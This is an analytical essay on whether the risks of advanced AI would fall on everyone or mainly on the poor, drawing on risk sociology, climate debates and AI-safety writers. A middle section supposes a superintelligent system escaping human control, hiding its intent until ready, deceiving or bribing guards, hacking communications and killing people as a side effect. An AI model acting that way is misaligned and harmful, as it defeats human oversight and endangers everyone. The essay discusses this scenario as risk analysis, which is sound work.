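# Whether the risks of advanced AI fall on everyone or mainly on the disadvantaged

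## What it means for a risk to be shared or unequal

The distribution of AI risk is about who would suffer if advanced artificial intelligence caused harm on a very large scale. Some people who warn of such harm think it would endanger everyone about equally (the universal view). Others expect it to hurt mostly people with little money or power, as they say other disasters described as universal have done (the concentration view). Still others think the answer depends on the kind of catastrophe, since an engineered virus and a collapse in the demand for human labour would harm different people (the conditional view). The disagreement bears on which dangers deserve attention first and who ought to have a say in managing them.

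In 2022, commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited time and money, briefly disputed whether AI harms fall mainly on the vulnerable. Olivia Addy had asked in a post, *Why does no one care about AI?*, why a danger that many of the forum's members ranked so high got so little attention elsewhere. One commenter answered that how much people care about a threat depends on whom it affects. Natural disasters strike everyone more or less equally, the commenter wrote, whereas AI harms fall overwhelmingly on vulnerable people, who are scarce in science and technology and have fewer ways to raise the alarm. Another commenter found this argument suspect, replying that there is no story in which misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with what people want) hurts only the poor.

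The first commenter then conceded that existential risk might be an exception, but said that every transformative technology so far had harmed people more the lower they stood in society, and that even a slightly misaligned AI would make existing harms worse. The critic compared AI to a full-scale nuclear war, in which privilege would not help much. The critic also noted that pandemics and climate change hurt the poor most and still get plenty of public discussion, so unequal harm could not explain the silence about AI. That is a fair answer to Addy's question, but it leaves open who would suffer from AI, and the critic concedes that two of the best-known global dangers are unequal.

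### Hazard, exposure, vulnerability and recovery

The weakest premise in the exchange is that natural disasters affect people equally. According to PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, an introduction from the United Nations' disaster-risk office, rich countries have the largest economic losses in absolute terms, but the human cost falls overwhelmingly on low- and middle-income countries. Specialists explain such gaps by dividing risk into components, and a United Nations working group has agreed on official definitions of them.

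A hazard is a damaging event or process, such as a virus, a flood or a cyberattack. Exposure is whether a person or place lies in its path, and how much of it reaches them. Vulnerability is how much harm a given exposure does, which depends on physical, social and economic conditions. Recovery is how fully and how fast survivors regain health, income and security. The official definition of a hazard excludes armed conflict, which has its own body of law, but a discussion of AI needs to include it because weapons are among the dangers. The IPCC's *Increasingly complex climate-related risks*, a diagram from the UN's climate-science panel, also includes responses as a factor that shapes risk. For example, a flood wall that protects one town can push the water into the next.

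Suppose a river floods two districts, Hillside and Riverside, with a thousand households each. Hillside is prosperous and mostly on high ground, while Riverside is poor and lies on the flood plain.

| | Hillside | Riverside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Households under water | 100 | 400 |
| Loss per flooded household | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Yearly income of such a household | $50,000 | $4,000 |
| Loss as a share of yearly income | 20% | 50% |
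| Total loss in the district | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |

Suppose the same flood hits two districts, wealthier Hillside and poorer Riverside. Hillside is worse hit in dollars, but Riverside is worse hit by the number of flooded homes or the share of a year's income that each family lost. A year later the gap has probably widened, because insurance has paid to rebuild the houses in Hillside, while families in Riverside have sold their animals or taken children out of school to pay for repairs.

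Now suppose that a dam upstream fails and the water kills everybody in both districts. Exposure and vulnerability are at their maximum in both, and nobody is left to recover. The outcome is equal, even though Hillside is still rich. Much of the argument about AI is over whether its disasters would harm people unequally, like the flood, or kill everyone, like the dam failure.

### Four questions that people run together

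Who is harmed and who recovers is only part of what people mean when they call a risk unfair. *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (Hermansson and Hansson, 2007) distinguishes the people exposed to a risk from those who benefit from it and those who decide about it, and draws seven ethical questions from the ways these roles combine. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) turns this idea into a procedure for sorting people by role, looking for troubling combinations, and then weighing the risks and benefits for each person and how these are distributed.

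The same person can face a risk, benefit from it and decide whether to take it, as a mountaineer does. But a worker in a chemical plant faces the risk and earns a wage from it while rarely setting the safety rules. A family living downwind may breathe the fumes without benefiting from the plant or having a say in how it is run. The owner, who decides and profits, may live in another city, away from the fumes.

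Adding recovery to these roles gives four questions to ask of any AI risk:

- Whom does the harm hit?
- Who recovers from it?
- Who creates the risk and profits from it?
- Who has a say in whether to run it?

People can be equally exposed to a risk without having an equal say in it, and the reverse is also possible. If a virus escapes from a laboratory and kills both the director and the cleaner, they suffer the same harm, but only the director had any authority over the work. Conversely, the residents of a town might all vote for a project knowing that its dangers will fall on one street. In the forum exchange, the first commenter was talking partly about who is in the room and who can raise an alarm, while the critic replied about who would be harmed, so both could be right. "The disadvantaged" is also ambiguous. It can mean people with less wealth, power or legal protection than their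 neighbours, or the populations of poorer countries, and a given disaster may spare one group and ruin the other.

### How large a disaster, and by what route

The forum critic had human extinction or the collapse of civilisation in mind, and the answer depends partly on the size of the risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls a risk "catastrophic" if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population over a wide area but still allows humanity to recover. Its historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 influenza, which killed 50 to 100 million people. An existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects.

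A catastrophe that reaches a tenth of humanity can be very unequal, because some groups may be much more likely than others to be in that tenth. Existential risks don't necessarily affect everyone equally either, though people often assume they do. Extinction would reach everyone, but Grey and Segerie also count as existential a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, and its rulers might live very well.

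AI could lead to disaster in several ways. People could use it as a weapon, for example to design a pathogen or automate cyberattacks on banks and power grids. They could become unable to correct or stop AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended. A small group in a government or company could use AI to seize power and keep it. Or, without any single system behaving badly, AI could slowly undermine livelihoods and institutions through mass unemployment, unreliable information and growing dependence on machines.

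Grey and Segerie warn that real cases will mostly mix these causes, as when competitive pressure leads a company to release a system before testing it properly. Some routes would end in one decisive event and others in smaller harms that accumulate, which affects how much time people have to avoid the harm.

### Ulrich Beck and the risk society

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck had made both commenters' arguments decades earlier, within a few pages of each other. In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the opening chapter of *Risk Society*, Beck (1986) observed that industrial societies had long fought over how to distribute wealth. As the richer countries got hunger under control, he argued, the by-products of industry also had to be distributed. He meant radioactivity above all, but also toxins in air, water and food. People cannot see these hazards and know about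 them only through science. Conflicts over these risks were joining the old conflicts over wealth, and in West Germany this had begun by the early 1970s.

The chapter states the concentration view plainly: "wealth accumulates at the top, risks at the bottom". Unskilled workers lose their jobs more often than skilled ones, and cheap housing stands next to the factories. People with money or education can escape such risks by moving house or knowing which foods to avoid. Beck objected to averages for the same reason. When a German expert council reported that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous on average, he compared this to two men with two apples, one of whom eats both, so that on average each has eaten one. The same objection applies to any single figure for the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe.

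But the book then argues that as risks grow, people have fewer private ways to escape them. A careful household can change its diet, but the same water main supplies every class, and polluted air was killing forests far from any factory. The book became famous for its summary of this point, "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic".

Beck called part of this process the boomerang effect, in which risks sooner or later catch up with the people who produce or profit from them. German farmers raised their use of artificial fertiliser from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare between 1951 and 1983, while intensive farming damaged the soil their own harvests depended on. The harm can also be financial, as when land near a planned power plant loses its value. Pesticides used in poor countries come back to the industrial countries that make them, in fruit, cocoa beans and tea leaves. The most extreme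 case is nuclear world war, which destroys rich and poor alike, including the aggressor.

Beck reconciled the two claims mainly by appealing to time and scale. The poor face the risks first and bear more of them, but as the total grows, the protection that others have bought stops working. On this account, everyone is either affected or "not-yet-affected". The slogan omits Beck's qualification that risks equalise "within their scope and among those affected by them". Smog affects everyone in it alike, but some people may be more likely than others to have to live there.

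Beck also did not expect inequality between countries to fade. Companies were moving hazardous industries to places with low wages and weak rules, and Beck saw a systematic attraction between extreme poverty and extreme risk. Beck's main example was the 1984 gas leak at a chemical factory in Bhopal, India. Beck quoted a press report of 3,000 deaths within the first week and as many as 200,000 people injured. Beck saw a new conflict opening between people who suffer from risks and people who profit from them, but thought it would divide society only partially, because the profits lose their worth as the damage spreads.

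Beck's claim that risks "sooner or later" reach the people who produce or profit from them is coherent as an account of where things are heading, but much shakier as an account of any particular moment. It gives no date, and the harm that comes back is often smaller than the harm sent out. Beck quoted a development expert who had watched people in Sri Lanka spread the pesticide DDT with their bare hands until they were white with powder. A tea drinker in Munich may swallow a trace of the same chemical, but the two exposures are hardly equal. Beck established that exposure spreads, yet vulnerability and recovery could stay as unequal as before. His chapter also has no measurements of who breathes how much of what, a gap that pollution researchers have since done a lot to fill. The levelling would be complete only in a nuclear war, which has not happened.

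Later events gave Beck's critics more evidence. In Global Dialogue's *Ulrich Beck, a European Sociologist with a Cosmopolitan Intent* (2015), fellow sociologist Klaus Dörre wrote that the analysis of ecological conflict might be the most convincing part of Beck's work. But he thought class had returned, with differences within countries sharpening and unequal wealth and unequal risk now driving each other. Beck had described post-war society as an elevator that lifted everyone together. Dörre compared it instead to a paternoster, an elevator whose cabins go up on one side because others go down on the other.

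The two halves of Beck's chapter lead to opposing predictions about AI. The forum critic's comparison with nuclear war matches Beck's limiting case, while the first commenter's remark about transformative technologies matches his rule that risks accumulate at the bottom of society. A company losing control of its own AI system would be a very clear example of the boomerang, because the harm would return to the company. The harm from job losses caused by AI might never reach the companies that built it.

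Beck hoped that common danger would create new alliances, and pointed to the citizens' movements against nuclear power and toxic waste, which drew in people of different classes and parties. But he doubted how far this would go. Industrial workers knew who they were and what they wanted, whereas a danger to everyone has no obvious constituency, and people who see no escape from a threat may stop wanting to think about it. One person who answered Addy made a similar point about AI, saying that most people find the problem worrying once somebody explains it well, but give it little thought because they see nothing they can do about it.

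## The case that an AI catastrophe would spare no one

The forum critic who could see no way for misaligned AI to hurt only the poor did not spell out the reasoning. It usually starts from the ways money protects people in other disasters. A pseudonymous writer on the same forum, A. Nobody, lists the private bunkers, fortified islands and security forces that billionaires count on, and grants that in most disasters they are right to. But artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks) would respect neither wealth nor negotiation, the post continues, and would leave nowhere to hide. Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

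1. In a catastrophe, wealth and power protect people by buying distance from the hazard, shelter against it, early information about it, or defenders.
2. Somebody builds an AI system more capable than any human institution, and people lose control of it.
3. Such a system could defeat all four kinds of protection.
4. It would in fact kill people wherever they are, on purpose or as a side effect of something else.
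5. So wealth and power would save no one.

People who give the argument quickly tend to leave out step 4, and then "could" turns into "would" without anyone noticing.

### Who makes the argument

The best-known public statement of concern about extinction from AI appeared in May 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories agreed on a single sentence, which begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, but nobody from Meta's leadership signed.

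The sentence's signatories committed themselves to less than people often suppose. Extinction would by definition reach everyone, so anyone who considers it a serious possibility accepts that one AI outcome would be equal. But the signatories gave no probability, and they made no claim about who would be harmed by disasters short of extinction. One of their two comparisons was to pandemics, which the forum critic had already conceded are unequal.

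Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) make a much stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very capable AI safe, and Nate Soares is its president. They write that if any group anywhere uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than any human, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they say this is not hyperbole. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, is a little more careful. It explains that the title does not express complete certainty, and is meant as a warning like one a person might shout at a friend who is lifting a vial of poison. Yudkowsky and Soares still think such an AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone than to keep some people alive.

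Their claim therefore applies only if somebody builds superintelligent AI, which they think people can still prevent. Some of the book's admirers doubt even this conditional claim. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general whose endorsement appears on the site, is sceptical that the current path leads to extinction, though he acknowledges that this may be a failure of imagination.

### What each step needs

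Step 1 requires the list of protections to be complete. The list covers most of what rich people buy, provided that "shelter" includes medicine and stored food, but it omits control of the AI system itself. A head of state or company founder whom the system still obeyed would not need a bunker, because the system would protect them. The argument therefore has to assume loss of control. If a small group used an obedient AI to seize power, its members might be entirely safe, and the argument would not apply to them.

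Step 2 also needs a system that can outperform armies, companies and governments, which is harder than outperforming individual experts. A reviewer of the book in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, supports the possibility of such a system by arguing that companies could speed up their progress by using AI to automate AI research, and that nothing in physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. These arguments don't address whether people would lose control of a superintelligence, which is the claim Yudkowsky and Soares are most confident about. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they hold that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

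Step 3 is easiest to judge one protection at a time. Distance helps against a hazard that stays in one place or fades, like a flood, but does little against one that spreads by itself or can search for people. A shelter needs air, filters, spare parts and eventually food, so an attacker who controls the surface can wait for supplies to run out. Early warning works only if the danger can be detected before it strikes, and a system capable of beating every government may also be capable of looking harmless until it is ready. A persuasive system could deceive or bribe guards, and their radios run on software that it might be able to hack.

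All of that sounds plausible, but it assumes that a large enough lead in intelligence would give an AI control over the physical world. A system that still relied on human workers to run its power stations and chip factories would lose both if it killed them. The assumption holds only once machines can maintain themselves, and how long that would take is one of the main disagreements between people who accept the argument and people who don't.

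The usual argument for step 4 is that AI would be indifferent to people rather than malicious. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if powerful AI systems do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Indifference supports the universal view better than hatred would. Draining a marsh kills the frogs without anyone hunting them, including the frogs with the best spots. But this holds only if the marsh is drained completely. An AI system that took over a tenth of the Earth's land and then stopped would leave billions alive, and the argument gives no basis for predicting who would survive.

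### The hydrogen bomb and the same argument in 1955

The argument is older than AI. On 23 December 1954, the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk called *Man's Peril*, about the effects of nuclear war. McMaster University's online exhibit *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* calls it the most celebrated of his broadcasts. The following July, Russell, Albert Einstein and nine other scientists issued *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which led to the Pugwash movement of scientists against nuclear war.

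The signatories wrote that "all, equally, are in peril." They thought the public had missed this because people still pictured nuclear war as the destruction of cities, which a person might escape by living somewhere else. Tests at Bikini atoll in the Pacific had shown that the danger reached much further. A bomb exploded near the ground throws radioactive particles into the upper air, and they come down later as dust or rain over a very wide area. The dust from Bikini had poisoned Japanese fishermen and their catch. Living far from a target no longer kept people safe, and the signatories saw no military steps left that could bring victory to either side.

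They also distinguished catastrophe from extinction, as writers on AI do now. They counted the deaths of everybody in London, New York and Moscow among the minor disasters of such a war, and wrote that the world might recover within a few centuries. Their main worry was that the war might end the human race.

They claimed less than Yudkowsky and Soares do. They reported that experts called the worst results possible, not certain. They also expected people to die in different ways, with death "sudden only for a minority" and most people declining slowly from disease. Wind determines where fallout lands, so some places might escape by luck, and researchers have since modelled who might survive a nuclear winter. The universal view of AI goes further, because a capable system could search for any places that had escaped.

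### Are there lifeboats for the rich?

The most direct debate about whether privilege protects people from a planetary danger has been about climate change. The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty started it in 2009 with the essay *The climate of history*. After decades of reading critics of capitalism and empire, Chakrabarty had concluded that their tools were still necessary but could not explain global warming on their own. The rich have survived many crises of capitalism, but this time, Chakrabarty wrote, "there are no lifeboats here for the rich and the privileged". The essay cited a drought in Australia and recent fires in wealthy parts of California as evidence, and compared anxiety about warming with the old fear of nuclear war.

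The sentence is better known than the passage around it. Just before it, Chakrabarty wrote that climate change would worsen the inequalities of capitalism and that some people would gain for a time at the expense of others.

Critics on the left objected anyway. Malm and Hornborg (2014), in *The geology of mankind?*, attacked the habit of treating humanity as a single actor. They argued that humankind in general neither created nor sustains the fossil-fuel economy, and that inequality among people is part of the crisis itself. They also rejected the lifeboat claim. Two years later the geographer Kathleen McAfee took up their objection in *The politics of nature in the Anthropocene*, writing that "the rich may face the same storms but they do have lifeboats". Another critic, Jessica Barnes, returned to the California fires and pointed out that a fire in a rich neighbourhood may be devastating,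 but is probably less so for households with insurance, fireproofing and a car to leave in.

Chakrabarty's (2014) first long response to critics of this kind, *Climate and Capital*, was mostly about the causes of warming. He imagined a fairer world with the same number of people, all prosperous and all burning cheap fossil fuel. Its climate would be worse than ours, because the poor emit so little now. The thought experiment shows that inequality is not what warms the planet, but it has no bearing on who can escape the warming.

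Chakrabarty (2016) replied about lifeboats in *Whose Anthropocene?*, a collection that also contained McAfee's and Barnes's essays. Chakrabarty found it ironic that left-wing scholars, like some rich people, assumed the rich could buy their way out however hot it gets. Climate change is not a business cycle, Chakrabarty argued, and it may contain tipping points that nobody can predict. Chakrabarty wrote of rich and poor that "They are not affected in the same way, but they are all affected." Runaway warming that led to a mass extinction would be bad for the rich too. A collapse of the human population would hurt the poor much more, but it would also take away the cheap labour on which the wealth of the rich depends. Chakrabarty added that the rich have descendants, and noted that the climate scientist James Hansen's book *Storms of My Grandchildren* was about Hansen's own grandchildren rather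 than those of friends in India or China.

I think the critics won the argument about the present. "All affected" is a much weaker claim than "no lifeboats", and Chakrabarty conceded that for now the damage falls more heavily on poor countries and on the poor within rich ones. Barnes was right about the fires, which were a bad example. Chakrabarty's reply holds up only at the extreme, if runaway warming destroyed the economy that makes people rich. *Beyond the Intimations of Mortality*, a Marxist critique of the 2009 essay, ends up close to this position. It grants that the climate crisis offers the rich no lifeboats, but adds that "lifeboat" means something different to a Syrian refugee crossing the Mediterranean than to the president of the United States.

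The AI debate is divided in the same way. Climate change gets worse gradually, so the rich can protect themselves for years. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect no such period once a superintelligence is acting against people, because they think it would win easily.

### A selfish reason to prevent it

Chakrabarty had a political reason for insisting on the point. McAfee wanted a movement of the many people whom climate change and capitalism impoverish. Chakrabarty wished that project well but put more trust in the "enlightened self-interest" of the rich. He argued that if the rich could buy their way out and only the poor suffered, rich countries would have no reason to act unless the poor were strong enough to force them. The signatories of 1955 had also hoped that self-interest would move people. They thought people failed to act because "mankind" is a vague word, and that they would act once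 they understood that the danger was to themselves, their children and grandchildren.

Applied to AI, this suggests that the people building it should be the most careful, since they understand the danger and cannot escape it. Their record so far doesn't fit that prediction very well. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and kept building it. Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote in their book that the race had only intensified since then.

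One explanation is that everyone shares the risk equally but not the gains. Suppose building a powerful AI system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of going well, and each person values the rest of their life at 100. If things go well, the company's founder gains 50 on that scale, and a farmer in a poor country gains 5.

| | Founder | Farmer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of dying | 10% | 10% |
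| Expected loss | 10 | 10 |
| Expected gain | 45 | 4.5 |
| Balance | +35 | −5.5 |
| Highest risk worth accepting | about 33% | about 5% |

The founder and the farmer would die in the same catastrophe, and each cares only about themselves. Yet the founder would accept any risk up to one in three, while the farmer would refuse anything much above one in twenty. Equal danger gives the founder a reason for caution, but not a decisive one.

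The numbers are invented, and the opposite could be true. A billionaire founder may get little out of another billion, whereas a farmer whose child has an incurable disease might gain enormously from AI that speeds up medicine. People who run laboratories may also care more about fame or being first than about money. But whatever the numbers, self-interest restrains people only when their expected loss is larger than their expected gain, and a shared risk determines only the loss.

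Competition further weakens the motive to hold back. If a rival is about to build the same system with the same risk, a founder who holds back saves nobody and gives up most of the gain. The signatories of 1955 likewise warned that a peacetime ban on hydrogen bombs would not survive the outbreak of war, because each side would expect to lose if only the other built them. They proposed abolishing war, which they admitted would require distasteful limits on national sovereignty. So even on their account, knowing that everyone was in danger was not enough without an agreement that bound both sides.

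The motive to be careful also depends on whether people believe they could escape. A laboratory head who expects to survive in a bunker has less reason to be careful, even if the bunker would be useless.

### Bunkers and other refuges

Some people in the industry have thought about refuges. Ilya Sutskever, who signed the 2023 statement, reportedly told colleagues when he was OpenAI's chief scientist, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Futurism took the remark from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) also covered the plan for Fortune in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*. According to Futurism, Altman has a stockpile of guns, gold and other resources, along with large properties.

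People who prepare for AI with guns and gold may still believe that an AI catastrophe would reach everyone. Guns and gold protect against other people when the police have stopped coming and the banks have closed. Futurism describes the fear behind such preparations as a fear of social order falling apart. A person could sensibly prepare for that and also think that no preparation would help against a hostile superintelligence.

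Online discussions among people who take the danger seriously contain a good objection to the claim that a refuge would save nobody. One participant in *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet?* expects that an AI system trying to eliminate humanity would weigh the resources it spent against the completeness of the result. Killing the last few thousand people might take more resources than it was worth, so there could be survivors, though with Stone Age technology at best. In another thread, *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, one contributor suggests that the system might keep some people for a purpose of its own, or might have no interest in humans and let them die out later as the environment decays. Another contributor replied that being harmless would not be enough, noting that humans kill a lot of ants. To survive, people would have to be useful to the system or take more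 resources to kill than they used up.

If the last survivors survived that way, they would not necessarily be rich. A private bunker has a generator, a communications link, supplies and contractors who know where it is. It is easier to find than a family living by fishing on a remote coast, and it has more worth taking. So even if some people survived, wealth might not have improved their chances. But if people died as a side effect, say from a drastic change in the atmosphere, a sealed bunker would protect its occupants better than a fishing village would, at least until its supplies ran out.

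Suppose the objection is entirely right, and private refuges save 8,000 people, all from the richest 1% of the world's 8 billion. That 1% is 80 million people, so 99.99% of them would still die. The refuges would protect their owners but barely lower the risk for the rich as a class. A wealthy person without a place in one would be as exposed as anyone else.

People who survived in a bunker would still need a way to live afterward, and after a global collapse there might be no one to rescue them. Chakrabarty's *Climate and Capital* cites the geologist P. K. Haff's estimate that without modern energy and communication networks, the Earth would support only about ten million people. Wealth is largely a claim on other people's work, so it would lose its value if those people were dead. Bunker guards might also see no reason to keep taking orders.

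I therefore don't think refuges weaken the universal view much, if people have lost control of a system far more capable than they are and it is using up the world they live in. In that case, nearly everyone's chance of survival is close to zero, however rich they are. The argument doesn't establish how likely such an event is, and doubts about steps 2 to 4 are doubts about whether it would happen at all.

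The argument applies much less to smaller disasters. Another participant in *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet?*, not the one who expected a few Stone Age survivors, thought survival much more likely if a narrow AI system, built for a limited task, caused a major disaster by accident. Such a disaster would be limited in area and duration, so distance, shelter, information and defenders would again protect people who could pay for them. If an automated cyberattack shut down a country's power grid for three months, a family with a well and a full pantry outside the city could wait for the power to return, while a family living on daily wages in a tower block would run out of water and food within days.

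## The case that AI risk falls hardest on the disadvantaged

People who hold the concentration view expect most of the harm from AI to resemble that blackout, in which the family in the tower block runs out of water first. Many also doubt that AI killing everyone is a serious possibility. One of them is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after Google fired her from its ethical AI team. Gebru told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that she asked Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI rather than climate change. He answered that climate change would not kill every human, whereas AI could. Gebru thinks billionaires focus on such dangers because they are too privileged to imagine anything else attacking them.

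### The pause letter and the replies to it

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 2,000 people signed, including Musk and Bengio. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Three days after the letter was published, four of that paper's authors objected.

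In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) wrote that the letter ignored harms already under way: companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data, synthetic media were spreading old prejudices, and a few people were gathering power. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on machine-made media, but wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills.

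The statement is about who is harmed now, who profits and who should decide. It does not predict who would die in a catastrophe, because it treats "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. It is therefore not enough on its own to show that catastrophic risk would fall mainly on the disadvantaged. Margaret Mitchell, one of its four authors, summarized their complaint in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, calling it "a privilege that some of us don't have" to ignore active harms.

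Later that year Myers West and Kak, the directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued in The Atlantic that the AI debate was happening "in a cocoon". They contrasted the extinction statement, and a warning from the British prime minister about losing control of AI, with what AI was already doing. Algorithms had wrongly denied people health cover and kept others in custody, and the Israeli military had used AI to select targets in Gaza. They wrote that such threats "disproportionately harm society's most vulnerable people."

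In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) take a more conciliatory line. They do not dismiss the risk of extinction, but want people to weigh it together with other existential threats, AI's current harms and its possible benefits, and to pay special attention to marginalised groups. They also find it inconsistent to halt AI because it might end humanity while doing little about nuclear weapons or climate change. This criticism assumes that those threats are at least as likely as AI to become existential. They call that assumption plausible but don't argue for it, and most people on the other side of the debate would reject it.

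The critics have since moved further apart. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus. AI Now's *Artificial Power* (June 2025) goes further, treating AGI as a myth that serves the companies claiming to build it. In November 2026, AI Now's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, was still separating real safety concerns from what the institute calls "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Gebru likewise called such claims overblown in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), and accused the companies of regulatory capture, or bending the rules to suit themselves.

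Some of this scepticism rests on a low opinion of the technology. *Artificial Power* describes AI products as unreliable, with no profitable use in sight. AI systems have become far more capable since, so that assessment is badly out of date. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains that the left has talked itself into mocking and ignoring AI. But the concentration view doesn't depend on AI being weak. AI Now says its case holds "whether or not the technology even works well", and a system that worked would give an employer or a police force more power over people than one that didn't.

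### The argument from history

The first commenter in the forum exchange argued that AI will harm people more the lower their social standing, because every transformative technology so far has done so. Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) make a scholarly version of this argument in *Decolonial AI*. They propose that AI developers use the history of colonialism for foresight, because it explains persistent patterns of power, and they write that vulnerable peoples "continue to bear the brunt" of the damage from innovation.

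AI Now relies on a shorter but more relevant record, more than a decade of automated decisions in banking, hiring and criminal justice. It argues that the newer systems come from an industry with the same incentives and fail in many of the same ways. This is the better inference, since a system that screens benefit claims next year will probably resemble one that screened them five years ago. But AI Now goes too far in claiming that the industry's solutions "always, eventually" make life worse for the most marginalised. A collection of harmful cases can show that a pattern exists, but not how often it holds. Vaccines and mobile phones have helped poor people a great deal, and Jecker and colleagues mention two new antibiotics that researchers found with AI.

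A more basic problem is that every disaster in the historical record left somebody to record it. The poor fared worse in those disasters largely because other people could pay to escape, so the record is informative about disasters that some people can escape. Bertrand Russell gave the classic example of this difficulty. A chicken that the farmer has fed every day of its life expects to be fed on the day he wrings its neck, because its evidence, though plentiful and accurate, comes only from earlier days.

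If an AI catastrophe would be unlike anything before, as this reply claims, then history can't be used to estimate its likelihood either. Jecker and colleagues quote Yudkowsky conceding that nobody can consult actuarial statistics on AI the way they could for asteroid strikes. The induction from past disasters also still applies to everything short of extinction, including disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people.

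### How harm reaches people who cannot refuse it

Critics who can explain why the disadvantaged suffer don't have to assume that the pattern will continue. They usually cite some combination of three causes.

Developers try out risky systems on people who cannot refuse. Mohamed and colleagues cite Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that tested tools on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, intending to use them later in British and American elections. It chose those countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed researchers and activists in India for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), and reported that companies treated Indian users as a petri dish for intrusive models and gave them little recourse. AI Now argues more generally that people with power use AI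 on people without power, who can neither opt out nor get a remedy when the AI makes a mistake. Its clearest example is immigration enforcement, because an asylum seeker who dislikes an automated decision can't go to another border agency the way a wealthy customer can change banks.

Companies and governments also put hazards where they expect the least resistance. Beck's example was the chemical plant at Bhopal. The reasoning is seldom as explicit as it was in 1984, when consultants from Cerrell Associates advised California's waste board to avoid putting incinerators near richer neighbourhoods, because residents of every class dislike having one nearby but richer residents have better means of stopping it. Critics of AI make a similar complaint about data centres. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) lists them among the things that talk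 of apocalypse distracts people from.

Losses also compound for people without savings. Suppose an automated system wrongly cuts off a family's income for three months. The family normally receives $300 a month and spends $280, so it is short by $840. If it has that much saved, it can rebuild its savings in three and a half years by setting aside the spare $20 a month. If it has to borrow the money at 5% a month, the interest starts at $42 a month, more than twice what it can spare, and the debt grows until the family sells something or stops eating properly.

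In *Ethics for the Majority World* (2022), Paola Ricaurte, a scholar in Mexico, traces a longer chain that starts with companies extracting data from people in poorer countries and ends with automated decisions for which nobody takes responsibility. People can also suffer because companies have no data about them. Jecker and colleagues report a 2018 estimate that an average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique generates none. A system trained on data from American households may work badly for households in Mozambique.

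African work on AI safety applies these causes to whole countries. According to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), AI may be less widespread in Africa, but its risks there are potentially more severe because of existing vulnerabilities and scarce resources. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) examined 35 speeches, press releases and public statements, along with the AI strategies of twelve African countries and the African Union. Across these documents, governments talked mainly about development and gave safety uneven attention, nearly all of it focused on near-term problems. Other regions also put adoption first, but according to the study this is more dangerous in Africa, where regulators have few resources and governments have little say in the international bodies that discuss AI.

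Whether higher vulnerability outweighs lower exposure depends on how deadly the disaster is. Jecker and colleagues use the standard formula, in which risk is hazard times exposure times vulnerability. But vulnerability has a ceiling, because a disaster can't kill more than everyone it reaches. Suppose a disaster reaches everyone in a rich country, and either everyone or half the people in a poor one.

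| | Deaths in the rich country | Deaths in the poor country, everyone exposed | Deaths in the poor country, half exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mild disaster | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Severe disaster | 50% | at most 100% | at most 50% |
| Disaster that kills all it reaches | 100% | 100% | 50% |

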